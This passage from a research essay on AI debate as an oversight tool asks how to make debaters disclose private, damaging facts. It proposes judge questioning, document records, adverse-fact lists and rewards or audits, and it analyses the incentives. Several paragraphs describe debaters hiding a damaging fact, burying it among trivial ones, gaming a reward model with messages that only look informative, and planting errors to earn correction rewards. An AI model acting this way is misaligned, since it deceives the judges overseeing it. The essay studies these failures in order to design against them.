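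Asking for evidence mattered more than challenging claims. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed invitations to quiet agents, and it also fell substantially when they removed requests for unshared facts. Removing challenges had a modest effect. Success stayed high when the system chose at random among the actions that passed the check, so much of the benefit may come from asking for private facts at all, more than from the exact timing. A comparison with a fixed schedule of the same requests would test this, but the main comparison was with agents that took turns without these requests.

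On a second set of tasks about group travel, the best controller was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for discussion in a fixed order. Models given every fact were right only 37% of the time, so these tasks were hard even when no facts were private.

When each agent holds only one private fact, as on HiddenBench, the agent that has spoken least is a good guess for who still holds something useful. This guess doesn't work for debaters who have equal speaking time and long documents, and they may also have reasons not to answer.

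### Disclosure rules for oversight debate

Four rules could bring out private facts in oversight debate. Researchers have tried only the first in the oversight debates described so far, where the debaters had read the same text. The other three are proposals, with some supporting evidence from cooperative groups.

| Rule | Closest test | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The judge may question the debaters | Oversight debates in which both debaters had read the same story | Extra rounds, and questions that miss the important fact |
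| The judge sees which documents each debater received | Human groups that knew who was expert in what | Debaters may open irrelevant files to hide the important one |
| Each debater must list the facts that hurt its case | AI agents whose facts the system disclosed automatically | Padding with trivial drawbacks |
| Debaters earn a reward for new evidence | AI agents with a common goal and a small bonus for sharing | Splitting, delaying or inventing facts |

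The first two rules should work better together. Judge-led questioning suits cases where only one party knows the damaging fact, but a judge who doesn't know what to ask may miss it, as TeamGym's coordinator often did. A record of documents would suggest topics to ask about. In the bridge debate, the judge could see that one debater had received an inspection report and ask about its findings on each support. The judge could also start with documents that neither debater had quoted. A debater can still answer evasively, and an honest one may need redirect examination to explain a bad answer.

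Requiring debaters to list adverse facts targets omission more directly. Automatic disclosure worked well on HiddenBench, but there the software attached the facts. A debater who writes the list can mention peeling paint and leave out the crack, or bury the crack among 50 minor defects. Irrelevant material can do serious damage, as it did in TeamGym's tax cases. A limit of, say, five facts, with the most damaging first, would reduce padding but give a debater who knows of six serious problems an excuse to omit one.

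It is hard to set the right size of reward for new evidence. Suppose that revealing the crack would lower a debater's chance of winning from 80% to 20%. If each new fact earns a tenth of the reward for winning, the debater will reveal facts that lower its chance by less than 10 percentage points and hide the crack, which would lower it by 60. The debater would reveal the crack only if doing so earned more than 0.6 of the reward for winning. But if every new fact earned that much, two trivial facts would earn more than a win.

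Giving larger rewards for important facts would avoid this, but somebody has to judge which facts are important. *Consilience* uses a language model to estimate whether a message adds new, relevant evidence, and a similar estimate could set the reward. Debaters trained to maximise that reward might learn to write messages that only look informative. A debater could also mislead the judge early on and then collect a reward for correcting the mistake.

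Penalising omissions may be easier than rewarding disclosure. Another copy of the model, with no side to defend, could check a debater's list of adverse facts against its documents. Hiding the crack gains the debater 0.6 of a win, so if these audits covered one debate in ten and always found the crack, the penalty would have to exceed six wins to outweigh that gain. If audits found the crack only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed twelve wins. Penalties that large would encourage debaters to pad their lists, because a debater that had honestly misjudged a fact's importance would risk the same punishment.

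If developers can have a neutral copy read every document, they can give its list directly to the judge and depend less on the debater's honesty. Random audits make more sense when there is too much material to check in every debate.
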